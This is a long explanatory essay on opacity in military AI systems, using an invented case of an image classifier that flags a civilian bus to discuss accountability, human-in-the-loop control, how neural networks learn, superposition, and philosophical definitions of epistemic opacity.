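# Opacity in AI systems: accountability, trust and the delegation of military judgement

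## What is an opaque AI system, and why does it matter in war who can explain it?

An opaque AI system is one whose outputs people can see but cannot explain. It takes in a photograph, a recording or a document and returns a label, a score or a recommendation, but neither its users nor its builders can say in useful detail why it produced that output and not another. People often call such a system a "black box". Most black boxes come from machine learning, in which a program extracts its own rules from examples instead of following rules written by engineers.

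Armed forces use systems of this kind to sort intelligence, propose targets and, in some weapons, trigger attacks. A person can therefore die because of an output that nobody can explain. Philosophers, lawyers and soldiers disagree about whether anyone can then be held responsible, and their disagreement depends largely on opacity. Opacity is the degree to which people cannot know or understand why a system produces its outputs. It has several kinds as well as degrees, but one invented case shows the basic difficulty.

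### A classifier and a bus

An army is hunting for mobile missile launchers, heavy trucks that drive away soon after they fire. Drones photograph the roads. An image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories, scores each vehicle on how likely it is to be a launcher and flags those with high scores. An officer looks at each flagged vehicle on a screen and approves or refuses a strike. The classifier did well in tests and has done well in the field for weeks. Then the officer approves a strike on a flagged vehicle that turns out to be a civilian bus.

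The classifier is a trained model. Its input is a photograph, which a computer stores as a grid of numbers. A small picture of 224 by 224 dots, with three colour values per dot, contains 150,528 numbers. The model multiplies these by other numbers, called weights, adds up the products and puts the sums through simple formulas. It repeats this process layer after layer until it produces a single output, a score between 0 and 1, such as 0.93. Before training, the weights are arbitrary and the scores are useless. Engineers then feed the model thousands of photographs that people have already labelled "launcher" or "other". After each batch, a program measures how far the scores were from the right answers and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. When the scores are good enough, training stops and the army receives the finished set of weights.

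Nobody wrote down what a launcher looks like. The engineers can open the file and read every weight, but they can't learn anything about trucks from a single weight of 0.0172. So an investigator who asks why the bus scored 0.93 can get the complete arithmetic and still not have a reason. Perhaps the model responded to the luggage rack, or perhaps to the dirt road the bus stood on, because most of the launchers in the training photographs stood on dirt roads too.

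In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) call a system a "black box" when no reliable method shows users, or even developers, how it gets from a given input to its output. They exclude programs that follow hand-written rules, which are generally transparent, and some small learned models, which people may be able to read through. They also treat opacity as relative to the person examining the system. An engineer may understand something that a soldier cannot, though there are too many weights for even the engineer to follow completely. If the makers retrain a model every few weeks, a reviewer may still be examining a version that the army has already replaced.

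### Autonomous weapons and decision support

In the bus case, the software advises and a person gives the order. Militaries also use machines that don't need a person to order each attack. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), adopts a definition of an autonomous weapon system as a weapon that can select and engage targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. The weapon attacks when its sensor readings match a "target profile", such as the shape, heat signature or speed of a type of military vehicle. The person who activates the weapon does not know exactly what it will hit, or when or where.

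Such a weapon need not contain any AI. A landmine fits the definition, and so do some of the guns that defend ships against missiles. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn point out in a 2026 article for the Council on Foreign Relations, *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, that in the 1980s the United States fielded weapons that detect and fire at incoming threats faster than any human. The word "select" should not suggest a choice, since Wood and Rebera insist that machines execute processes and do not decide anything. Machine learning changes what can go into the target profile. An old profile might be a speed and a radar echo, which an engineer can state in a sentence, whereas a learned one is a few million weights.

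A decision-support system is software that gives people assessments, target nominations or proposed courses of action to help them decide. According to the ICRC's *Deciding under algorithms* (2026), such AI systems are now fully integrated into armed conflicts, where military staff use them to plan attacks, choose targets and evaluate the effects.

The two uses sit at different points in the work of choosing and attacking a target. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, condense several published military doctrines into a cycle of four phases:

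1. Commanders set the goals, such as stopping missile fire on a city.
2. Staff identify targets, draw up lists and match each target with a means of attack.
3. Units carry out the mission: they find the actual vehicle and strike it.
4. Analysts assess the result.

In practice the phases overlap and loop back. Autonomous weapons operate only in the third phase. Decision support is already used in the second, third and fourth, but Blanchard and Bruun judge that its direct use in the first is still mostly an aspiration. Staff could use the classifier in the bus case the night before the strike, when they compile a list of suspected launchers, or minutes before it, when somebody has to confirm that this vehicle is one of them. If they use it both times, the officer may take the second flag as independent confirmation of the first, when the same model has only repeated its error.

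Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an interactive account of a fictional strike that Airwars says is based on technology now in military use, shows how many AI outputs can contribute to one strike. Software flags unusual traffic at a disused community centre. A second program translates an intercepted text message from a dialect the analyst cannot read, and a third rates the phone's owner seven out of ten for likely membership of the enemy army, just enough to class him as a fighter. The analyst has three minutes to review the evidence and skips part of it. Then a drone's recognition software reports trucks, crates and men of military age. A human signs off more than once, each time relying on earlier outputs that the person signing has had little chance to check. The story was invented by a critic and isn't evidence of how often this happens, but it shows that an investigator may have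 to explain half a dozen systems rather than one.

A mistake also leads to harm differently in the two uses. If the recognition software in an autonomous weapon mistakes a bus for a launcher, the attack follows unless something stops it. Blanchard and Bruun observe that the same mistake in a decision-support system causes harm only if a human accepts the output and acts on it. In Wood and Rebera's example, security software flags an unarmed person as a threat, but an operator looks at the video, sees no weapon, and takes no action. If the same software is in a weapon that fires by itself, perhaps beyond radio range, there may be nobody to catch the error. However, the example depends on the operator being able to see the mistake in the video. An officer with a grainy picture of a long vehicle, taken from several kilometres up, may have no better evidence than the software's score.

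People in the field disagree about where decision support ends and weapons begin. Horowitz and Kahn say that decision-support systems are not weapons, because humans decide what to do with the targets they receive. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, argues that the software that fuses sensor feeds and picks targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. Some equipment can be either. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the American Patriot missile system, which has a manual mode, in which the operator fires, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages the target independently of the operator. Because the hardware is the same in both modes, classifying it does not settle who is responsible for a given launch. It seems better to ask what a person was able to know and do between the system's output and the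 explosion.

### In, on and off the loop

Three standard terms describe the human's part, and Simpson defines them in *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*. Humans are *in* the loop, like the officer in the bus case, when they take an active part in finding and engaging the target and the system needs their explicit authorisation before it engages. They are *on* the loop when they monitor a system that can proceed without them and can stop or change what it does. They are *off* the loop (many writers say "out of" it) when the system identifies and engages targets with no human involvement.

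*Warfare* (2026) treats the difference between a human being on the loop and off the loop as generally one of degree. It cites the US Navy's Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome, the rocket interceptor. Both may allow a human to intervene, but events move too fast for a human to monitor and react at anything like the machine's pace. A pistol that fires once for each pull of the trigger is at the other end of the scale because it does nothing without a person.

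Some defence writers would drop the vocabulary of loops altogether. A commentary in War on the Rocks objects that it implies continuous human oversight, which even conventional weapons lack, since nobody supervises an artillery shell in flight. On this view, what matters is the judgement that an accountable person makes before releasing the weapon. The U.S. Department of Defense similarly requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The objection is fair for shells, but a gunner who fires one knows roughly where it will land. Opacity makes it doubtful whether the user of a learned system knows anything comparable.

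Keeping a person in the loop does not guarantee human control. Blanchard and Bruun warn that haste and automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should have raised doubt) can reduce an operator to passive approval, so that a decision-support system effectively functions as an autonomous weapon.

### Who needs the explanation

Holland Michel (2020), in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, distinguishes the demand that military AI do what people expect from the demand that it do so for intelligible reasons. The officer might know from long testing that 97 of every 100 vehicles flagged by the classifier are launchers, but have no idea why. She can then predict its record over a month, but not which vehicles it will get wrong. *'Explicability' as a way to secure accountability*, by Article 36, an organisation that works on the control of weapons, ties the two demands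 more closely together. It describes opacity as a barrier to the user's understanding, and therefore to predicting outcomes and accounting for them. This inference holds better for a single case, such as the mistake that kills the passengers, than for the classifier's long-run record.

Different people need an explanation at different times. Before the strike, the officer needs to know whether this flag is reliable. A legal adviser may ask, as the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) does, whether a process with an inexplicable outcome can count as discriminating, meaning that it distinguishes military targets from civilian ones. After the strike, investigators need to know what went wrong and who could have prevented it, and the dead passengers' families want an answer too. An engineer at the manufacturer may know that the training photographs contained hardly any buses.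 If the company never shared that knowledge, it didn't help the officer, and the fact that someone there could have explained the error is a reason to scrutinize the company.

Blanchard and Bruun name two sources of trouble for such an inquiry. The first is the black box itself, and the second is the "problem of many hands", which arises because the system's behaviour reflects decisions by many people, from those who collected the data to those who set the threshold for a flag. The two are easy to confuse, but solving one does not solve the other. An inquiry could trace every decision about the classifier to the person who made it without learning why the bus scored 0.93. Even if engineers found out why, the inquiry might still be unable to establish who was at fault.

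### Responsibility, accountability, liability, reliance and trust

A person is **morally responsible** for an outcome if she is a fitting target of praise, blame or a demand for justification because of it. On most accounts, this requires some control over what happened and some knowledge, or at least the chance to have known. **Accountability** is a relation in which one person must answer to others for an outcome and can face consequences. **Legal liability** is exposure to a legal penalty or a duty to compensate. The three often occur together, but not always. For example, an employer may have to pay for a driver's crash without having done anything blameworthy, and someone who is to blame for an outcome may never be held to account.

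**Reliance** is acting on the expectation that something will work, as drivers do with their brakes. **Trust**, on many accounts, adds an expectation of good will or commitment, which is why we feel betrayed when a friend lets us down but not when brakes fail. Military writers often use "trust" for both. When Simpson asks whether a commander facing a surprising recommendation should trust the AI or herself, much of the question is about reliance.

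The ICRC holds that humans must determine whether the attacks they plan, decide upon or carry out are lawful, and that they remain accountable for those determinations. This establishes who is legally answerable, but not whether an officer deserves blame, since a rule can make someone answerable for something she had no way of knowing.

### A barrier in principle or in practice

Suppose a ball breaks a neighbour's window and nobody saw who threw it. The neighbour cannot blame anyone, but only for want of evidence, and a camera would have supplied it. This is a practical barrier: better tools, records, training or institutions could remove or reduce it. Now suppose there was a camera, and the film shows a child of eighteen months. The neighbour knows everything about the throw and still cannot fittingly blame the child, who was incapable of understanding what a ball does to glass. A sharper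 film would change nothing. This barrier is one of principle, because no amount of effort, money or better procedure could remove it. (It protects the child only. A parent who handed over the ball beside the window is another matter.)

The central dispute about opaque systems is which of these the bus case resembles. If the barrier is practical, the army can address it by keeping the photographs and scores, testing the classifier on buses, giving the officer more time, and requiring the manufacturer to disclose what it knows. If the barrier is one of principle, the officer is more like the child, because blame would require an understanding that no human could have had. There may then be a harm for which somebody ought to be responsible, but nobody who meets the conditions for responsibility. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

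Even if no human can understand a model, it does not follow that no human can be responsible for what it does. Wood and Rebera hold that virtually all systems trained on large datasets are opaque in principle as well as in practice, yet they argue that people of good character and trained judgement, with a minimum of knowledge about what a system can do, may still use it responsibly. The officer may have needed to know only that the classifier had never been tried on a road with a bus route, which a person could have told her without knowing what the weights were doing.

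## What makes a machine-learning system opaque?

Nobody wrote the rule that turned the photograph of the bus into a score of 0.93, and the rule exists only as a mass of numbers too large and too entangled for a person to read. Either fact alone would be less of an obstacle, because people can often read a short rule that somebody else wrote, and they can summarise a very long program if they know what its programmers meant each part to do.

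### A rule that nobody wrote

The training procedure itself is well understood. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) notes that students in a first machine-learning class often have to program it themselves. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, describe the usual method, gradient descent. After the model has scored an example, the training program calculates a slope for every weight, which is how fast the error would grow if that weight increased slightly and the others stayed the same. It then moves each weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error.

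new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope

The learning rate is a number that engineers pick to control the size of the steps.

An example with two weights is enough to show what this can produce. Suppose each photograph is reduced to two facts, whether the vehicle is long and whether it stands on a dirt road, each coded 1 for yes and 0 for no.

score = a × long + b × dirt

The score should be 1 for a launcher and 0 for anything else. The two training photographs show a launcher on a dirt road and a goods lorry on asphalt. Both weights start at 0, the learning rate is 0.5, and the slope for each weight is (score − correct answer) × input. The launcher scores 0 when it should score 1, so the program raises both weights to 0.5. The lorry then scores 0.5 when it should score 0, so the program cuts *a* to 0.25 but leaves *b* unchanged, because the lorry is not on dirt. After twenty rounds,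 *a* is 0.001 and *b* is 0.998. The model now scores both photographs almost exactly right, but it also scores a bus on a dirt road 0.999, when it should score 0.

Every number in this model is visible and anyone can redo the sums. Together, the numbers amount to the rule "dirt road means launcher", which no engineer wrote or officer approved. The weights don't contain a reason for the rule. Launchers may really leave the asphalt to fire, in which case the road is weak but genuine evidence, or the photographer may never have come across a lorry on a dirt road. The value of *b* would be 0.998 in both cases, so somebody has to go back to the photographs and the people who took them to find out which is true.

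Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?* describes a similar problem in a hospital study. Researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were at low enough risk to be treated at home. Of the methods they tried, neural networks (layered models like the bus classifier) were right most often. Another method produced rules that people could read, and one of them was to send home pneumonia patients who also had asthma, even though such patients are extremely vulnerable to complications. The pattern in the data was real, because the hospital had been sending these patients to intensive care, where they did well. Doctors caught the problem because they could read the rule. The neural networks had learned from the same records and may well have picked up the same pattern, but nobody could check.

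Stein and Raidl explain that in a large network, the adjustment to each weight also depends on the current values of all the others, and in turn affects their next adjustments. As a result, no simple chain leads from a particular photograph to a particular weight. Small differences in the training data can also have large effects. They cite an experiment by Koh and Liang in which a change to one training image, too slight for anyone to see, flipped the trained model's predictions on 16 of 30 test images. Koh and Liang designed that change to do damage, and ordinary noise in a photograph should do much less. Even so, an engineer could look through the entire training set and miss the detail that mattered. The starting weights also affect the result. In one comparison, drawing them from a wider or narrower range changed the error rate on test data by as much as 12 per cent. Engineers who have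 the code, the data and every setting often still have to run the training to find out even roughly how it will turn out.

### Four billion sums for one picture

A person can check the two-weight model in a few seconds. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) describes a family of image networks whose 50-layer version takes a 224-by-224-pixel picture, the size used in the bus case. For each picture, it performs 3.8 billion multiply-adds (rounded here to 4 billion), each of which multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. A person who checked one every second, without sleeping, would need about 127 years. The 152-layer version performs 11.3 billion, which would take about 358 years to check.

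Language models are far larger. *Kimi K3*, the Chinese company Moonshot AI's summary of a model it released in July 2026, lists 2.8 trillion weights, of which 104 billion are active for each token (a word or a piece of one). At one multiply-add per active weight, a person doing one per second would need some 3,300 years to check the computation for a single token. Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* reports that developers can download the weights and run the model themselves, so secrecy isn't the obstacle here.

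Spending 127 years checking the network's calculation would probably not be worthwhile, because it would only confirm that these weights and this photograph give 0.93, which the computer had already worked out. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, argues that people generally cannot translate a trained network's formula into an intelligible account of the thing it models.

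The length of the calculation is therefore only part of the problem. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any flat map, using a computer to work through more cases than a person could reasonably check by hand. They could still explain what their program did with each case, because they had designed the procedure. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* argues that if a deep neural network did the same job, people would not generally be able to say how it was evaluating the cases. The bus classifier's calculation is also too long to follow, but there is no designer's plan to explain what it does.

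*Understanding Artificial Neural Networks* (Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel, 2026) argues that it is a mistake to call these systems black boxes, because engineers built their structure and know both their purpose and the function they were meant to approximate. The paper adds that pendulums and databases can also behave unpredictably, and that the air of mystery helps to sell AI. Engineers do know these things about their systems, but an inquiry into the bus strike would also need to establish which properties of the photograph raised the score. Without that information, an army could know that its engineers had asked for a launcher detector but not whether the system was actually detecting dirt roads.

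### Units that take part in many concepts

A big network would be much easier to interpret if each of its units responded to only one thing. A unit, often called a neuron, adds up its weighted inputs and passes on a number. If one unit responded to wheels and another to sand, an investigator could list which units were active for a picture of a bus. Some units do behave like this, but Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, found that such units seem rare in large language models. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a unit that responds to city names, date formats, pieces of program code and people's names, depending on the context.

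The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features (roughly, properties of the input) than it has dimensions (roughly, units in a layer). *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can work with just one number. Adapting the paper's example to photographs, suppose a unit gives +1 if the picture contains a crane, −1 if it contains snow, and 0 if it contains neither. A later layer treats a positive number as a crane and a negative number as snow. This goes wrong only when both are present, because they cancel out to 0. If each appears independently in one picture in 100, both appear together in one picture in 10,000. Both readings are then wrong, giving two errors per 10,000 pictures. A unit that recorded cranes perfectly and ignored snow would produce 100. A training procedure that only reduces error would therefore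 tend to make features share units.

With two units there is room for three features:

| Feature in the picture | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Crane | 1 | 0 |
| Snow | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Bridge | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Unit 1 responds to all three features, while snow and bridges are each spread over both units. An investigator who looked only at Unit 1 and found −0.5 could not tell snow from a bridge. Together, the two units identify a feature exactly if it appears alone. If all three appear at equal strength, both units read 0, as they would for a picture containing none of them, and later layers could not distinguish the two pictures. Real layers have hundreds or thousands of units, and the same sharing works as long as few of the features are present at once.

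Researchers are still studying how far superposition explains actual networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls it a hypothesis, although it reports that researchers have repeatedly found units with several unrelated meanings. It also says superposition is not inevitable, because standard designs allow training to pack features together but don't require it, and a more constrained design might not allow it. Shi and colleagues add that mixed units are not proof of superposition. Two features can have directions at right angles to each other and still both affect the same two units, if those directions lie at 45 degrees to the units. Either way, looking for the meaning of a single unit is the wrong way to explain the bus.

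Methods for recovering the features themselves have had mixed success, and a recovered feature may not match anything people have a word for. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), which draws on the philosopher Paul Humphreys, warns that learned quantities may have no clear meaning even for experts in the subject. A launcher classifier could rely on a blend of dust, shadow length and image sharpness that no photo analyst has ever used.

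### Odd pictures and new versions

Nobody has written down the line between "launcher" and "other", so nobody can read off which pictures lie close to it. *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2016) describes how minimal changes to an image can make an otherwise impressive network misclassify it. Arithmetic for a single-layer model shows one way this can happen. The model multiplies each of the picture's 150,528 numbers by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose that brightness runs from 0 to 1, that the weights have an average size of 0.005, and that every number is shifted by 0.004, about one step on the usual 256-step scale, each in whichever direction lowers the total. No human viewer would notice the change, but the total would fall by 150,528 × 0.004 × 0.005, or about 3. With the standard formula for turning totals into scores (the logistic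 function), that is enough to lower a score from 0.95 to just under 0.5.

Such a shift needs an adversary who knows the weights or can probe the model, and mud on a lens will rarely have the same effect. A more common concern is an image unlike anything in the training set. The two-weight model's training set contained no buses, and no long vehicles on dirt other than launchers, yet the model still produced 0.999. Its formula has no separate output for unfamiliar inputs. Designers can add a check for them, but testing is needed to find out how well the check works.

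Retraining can change the rule again without anyone editing it. If someone adds a photograph of a bus on a dirt road, labelled "other", to the two training pictures, the best fit to all three is *a* = 0 and *b* = 0.5. The bus and the launcher then both score 0.5. The change is easy to trace in a model this small, but an engineer who had spent months working out what certain units did in a large model would have to check whether any of those findings still held for the new version.

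### Which systems are opaque?

Not all military software has these problems, and the label "AI" is a poor guide to which software does. It is more useful to ask where a system's rules came from and which parts of the system a person can read.

| Type of system | Source of the rule | What a person can read |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based software | Engineers write it | The rule, if the program is not too long |
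| Small learned model | Training on examples | The whole rule, including patterns nobody wanted |
| Image network | Training on labelled pictures | Every weight, but no stated rule |
| Large language model | Training on vast amounts of text, with a prompt steering each answer | The prompt, the answer and, if the maker releases them, the weights |

Most autonomous weapons now in service belong in the first row. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, points out that the vast majority follow fairly clear targeting parameters and usually contain no AI. Anti-radiation missiles home in on the radio signals of radar stations and jammers, and anti-tank munitions detect heavy vehicles by their vibration, sound or radar echo. Wood argues that soldiers need to know when such weapons will work and when they won't, and that an explanation of the weapons' inner reasoning is irrelevant.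 This seems right about opacity, but it doesn't make the weapons safe, since a munition that follows a readable rule about engine noise may still hit a tractor.

Small learned models show that training on data does not by itself make a system opaque. The hospital's readable rules were learned from data, just as the neural networks were. But a model in a readable format can still be too large to follow. A decision tree (a series of yes-or-no questions) is easy to follow with ten branches, but not with a million. Rule-based software can also become too large to follow, but its engineers can usually find the line of code that produced a result, and someone wrote that line for a reason.

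An image network performs one long calculation, whereas a language model repeats its calculation for every token. Each token it produces becomes part of the input for the next, so an early slip can affect the whole of a report. According to Moonshot AI, Kimi K3 sends each token to 16 of 896 blocks of weights, called experts, so different parts of the model may handle neighbouring words. Many systems also pick tokens partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. A language model can offer a fluent justification when asked, but the same process produces that justification, and an officer would need further evidence that it describes what produced the first answer.

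### When several components feed one screen

An officer rarely sees the raw output of a single model. A targeting system might send a classifier's score to a database of earlier sightings, pass the match to a language model that writes a two-line summary, and put a red marker on a map. These steps discard information. If the map shows the same marker for every score above 0.7, the officer cannot tell a score of 0.71 from one of 0.99.

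The cause of a bad strike may then be a mismatch between components. Suppose the classifier's makers regarded a score of 0.71 as worth a second look, but the map's designers treated it as a detection. Both teams met their specifications, and an engineer could fully explain either component and still miss the mistake. The same mistake could occur between two simple, rule-based programs. To reconstruct what happened, investigators would need the original score, the threshold, the database as it stood at that minute and the exact version of every component. Even these records may not be enough if a system is allowed to rewrite its own programs during operation because, as Wood and Rebera note, people may be unable to tell afterwards with certainty what code was running.

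## How does epistemic opacity differ from other kinds of opacity?

A process is epistemically opaque to a person when that person does not know everything that matters about how it reaches its result. Most of the other kinds of opacity that philosophers have named are narrower. Some are defined by the cause of the ignorance, such as a company's secrecy or the size of a network. Others are defined by what people are ignorant of, such as the learned rule or the version of the software that ran on a given day. An inquiry into the bus strike would need to distinguish them, because a remedy for one may do nothing for another. For example, if the manufacturer published all its weights, the secrecy would end, but the engineers would understand the system no better than before.

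### Humphreys's two definitions

Paul Humphreys, a philosopher of science, made opacity a topic in the study of computer simulations, programs that trace how something such as the climate changes over time. In 2004 he called simulations opaque because people cannot directly inspect and verify most of the steps between the start and the end. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, treats a more general definition, from 2009, as Humphreys's mature view. On this definition, a process is epistemically opaque to an agent X at a time t if and only if X does not know, at t, every epistemically relevant element of it. An element is epistemically relevant if it matters for justifying or understanding the result. Humphreys also defined a stronger notion, *essential* opacity, which applies when X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all those elements.

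Both definitions make opacity relative to a particular knower, and the weaker one also makes it relative to a time. The classifier is less opaque to an engineer who knows how few buses the training photographs contained than to the officer. If the officer reads the engineer's report six weeks after the strike, the classifier becomes less opaque to her too, though that does not change what she knew when she approved the strike. San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, argues from such differences that opacity comes in degrees and people can often reduce it. Essential opacity limits how far a person can reduce it, because her own capacities prevent her from learning everything about some processes.

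The lowest achievable level of opacity may be far below what anyone has reached so far. Humphreys's definition also sets a very demanding standard, because it requires knowing *all* the relevant elements. Someone who knew every relevant step but one would still face an opaque process, even if the missing step made no difference to the bus.

### Checking the sums and understanding the score

Beisbart's main objection to the 2009 definition is that it is unclear about what it means to know an element and which elements are relevant. Knowing an element could mean knowing that it exists, what it is for, what went in and came out, or whether the result was correct. If an investigator divides the classifier's work into large pieces, such as "the network turned the photograph into a score", the pieces are clearly relevant, but there are so few that she can easily know something about each. If she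 divides it into single multiplications, there are too many to know, but it is doubtful that each one is relevant. Either way, the classifier might not count as opaque. Relevance also cannot simply depend on what the person wants to know, because the classifier would then stop being opaque to an officer who lost interest in it.

Juan Durán and Nico Formanek proposed a revised definition of epistemic opacity in 2018. They treat the process as a justification, an argument from the starting assumptions to the output, and call it opaque to someone who lacks access to its steps and cannot survey them all. The idea of surveying comes from the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko, who called a mathematical proof surveyable if mathematicians can check it by hand. The computer proof of the four-colour theorem fails this test, and so do almost all simulations. The revised definition avoids the problem of whether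 to divide the process into large or small pieces, because the whole calculation is too long to check by hand either way.

But it captures only part of what people want to know. Beisbart points out that the argument inside a simulation is conditional, showing only that the output follows from the model and the starting conditions, whether or not the model resembles anything real. Checking every step of the classifier's computation would confirm only that the 0.93 was calculated correctly.

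Beisbart makes the same point with an imaginary super-scientist called Susan, who knows every relevant computation in a simulation and has checked them all. Despite this knowledge, she may not understand how the computations are connected. For example, she may know that a variable rose above 1 at one step without knowing which earlier values caused this. She may also not know what would have happened if one of the steps had gone differently. If she had checked the bus classifier, she might have no idea whether the bus would have scored 0.93 on asphalt.

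Beisbart therefore defines a method as opaque to the extent that average scientists, having set it up and applied it for the first time, find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. He borrows the philosopher Alison Hills's account of understanding, on which someone who understands a result can also work out how slightly different circumstances would change it, and which circumstances would have led to a slightly different result. His example is a climate model that predicted a sea-level rise of 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. Climate scientists know the model's equations and starting conditions, so they know in outline why it gave that figure. But they cannot easily say how a different treatment of clouds would have changed the figure, or what they would have to change to get 0.32 metres.

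The bus classifier's results are harder to explain than the climate model's, but the classifier is much easier to experiment with. Beisbart thinks scientists can know why a simulation gave its result because they can explain it in terms of the oceans, the atmosphere and the equations that link them. Nobody gave the classifier an equation about trucks, so its engineers have no such explanation. When critics suggest that scientists could learn what would have happened by rerunning a simulation with changes, Beisbart replies that this takes a lot of computing time. A low-resolution version of the climate model took about four hours to simulate a single month on one kind of processor, whereas an image classifier needs a fraction of a second to produce a result. An investigator can replace the dirt road in the photograph with asphalt and see at once how the score changes, but she learns only about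 the changes she thinks to make. If the luggage rack caused the error and she never paints it out, she will miss it. Beisbart leaves open whether machine learning is more opaque than simulation, and the comparison suggests that the answer depends on whether one means explaining a result or finding out what would have changed it.

He also considers defining opacity as the *impossibility* of knowing and understanding, but rejects this because nobody could then overcome it. That seems right for military purposes, where people want to know whether a new test or record has made a system less opaque. Humphreys's reference to a particular person is also worth keeping, because what matters is how opaque the system was to the person on duty when the bus appeared, rather than to the average scientist.

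### Secrecy, lack of skill and scale

Jenna Burrell's 2016 article on machine learning, the usual source for classifying opacity by cause, identifies three causes. Companies and governments may keep a system secret. People may lack the technical skill to read what they have. Even skilled people with full access may not understand a network, because it works by adjusting huge numbers of values at once, while humans reason in concepts and words. All three could affect the bus inquiry. The manufacturer might refuse to hand over its test results, the officer might be unable to read them, and the engineer who wrote them might still not know why this bus scored 0.93.

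Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, sets aside the first two causes, secrecy and lack of skill, and deals only with opacity that troubles skilled and knowledgeable people. This makes sense for the philosophy of science, but in a war those two causes may be responsible for more of the harm, and they are easier to remove.

Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, classifies opacity by who does not know how a system reached a decision and whether anyone could find out. In "shallow" opacity, the person affected by the decision does not know, but the institution that uses the system could find out. For example, a bank might refuse a credit card and say only that "the system has decided". In "standard" opacity, the experts do not know either. Müller is not quite consistent about whether they could find out. He writes that standard opacity concerns what experts can know "even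 after research", but he introduces his third kind by contrasting it with cases that an expert analyst can overcome. The inconsistency is understandable, since nobody yet knows how much research on networks will explain.

Müller's third kind, "deep" opacity, is the one that no expert could remove. It concerns data, and is not a more severe version of the problem with neural networks, as the name might suggest. Suppose a hospital asks whether a set of patient records is anonymous. Analysts can say what a particular method will reveal about those records, but not what a future method will reveal, or what someone will learn by combining them with another set. A nationality usually identifies nobody, but it may identify the only patient who has it. An army that shares its archive of road photographs with an ally likewise cannot guarantee that nobody will one day use the archive to work out where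 its convoys stop at night. This ignorance could matter a great deal, but it is unrelated to why the bus scored 0.93.

All these accounts explain opacity largely by what some person lacks, whether access, skill or a large enough mind. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not arise from the knower's limits, and that improving the knower would not reduce it. The classifier may be an example. If the army has retrained the model since the strike and kept no copy of the old weights, a being with unlimited patience and intelligence could tell no better than the engineer what the old version had computed, because the file is missing. Cases like this are a good reason not to define every kind of opacity by the observer's abilities.

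### The algorithm, the code and the run

Creel asks which part of a system people can see into, and distinguishes three kinds of transparency:

- *Functional* transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the general procedure that turns inputs into outputs.
- *Structural* transparency is knowledge of how the program's code carries out that algorithm.
- *Run* transparency is knowledge of the program as it actually ran on one occasion, with its particular hardware and input data.

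Understanding a program in one way does not guarantee understanding it in others. Programmers can write the same algorithm in many different ways, so someone may know what a program does without understanding its code. Climate models have the opposite problem. Over the years, programmers add small patches that make the parts work together but have no basis in climate theory. Each patch may be readable, but with enough of them nobody can be sure what algorithm the whole program follows.

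Creel notes that a learning system contains at least two algorithms, a well-understood one that guides the learning and a learned one that engineers cannot read. The code that multiplies the weights may be short and clear, which gives engineers a good deal of structural transparency but little insight into how the system identifies launchers. Run transparency depends on what records someone kept of the run.

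Where full transparency is out of reach, Creel recommends working out which partial kind would help with the task. For example, an army that cannot state its classifier's rule can still keep a complete record of every run. In 2004 Humphreys had advised scientists to stop insisting on transparency where they cannot have it, and to improve opaque models by trial and error. Creel disagrees, partly because the people who work with these systems have good reasons to want more transparency. Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider, for instance, have considered using neural networks to sort particle collisions. The detector registers 600 million collisions a second and the sorting procedure discards all but about 100, so a mistake in it could throw away a discovery without anyone noticing.

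Philosophers who study neural networks draw a related distinction between *how* a network learned and *what* it learned. How it learned is the path by which training arrived at its weights, and what it learned is the set of properties in the data that the trained network responds to, such as dirt roads. People can understand either one without understanding the other. In one experiment, physicists had networks look for signs of a hypothetical new particle in simulated collisions. When the physicists evened out the data so that the particle's mass was no longer informative, the networks did worse but still beat chance. When they also removed a quantity tied to the angles at which the particles flew out, the networks did no better than chance. The physicists had found out what the networks relied on without following the training. In another experiment, researchers tracked how much information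 each layer of a network held about its inputs and targets during training. Their data were patterns of dots on a sphere, which could have stood for almost anything, so their results concerned only how the networks learned.

For the bus inquiry, knowing what the classifier relied on is usually more urgent than knowing how it worked. If investigators knew that it relied on dirt roads, they could warn other units that afternoon. They would need to know how it worked to explain why it had come to rely on dirt roads, and perhaps to stop the next version from doing the same.

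### Opacity and unpredictability

An opaque system can be highly predictable, both in its long-run record and in its individual outputs. In the officer's case, 97 of every 100 flags are launchers. If someone gives the classifier the same photograph twice, it will return 0.93 both times, as long as nobody has changed the weights or the software.

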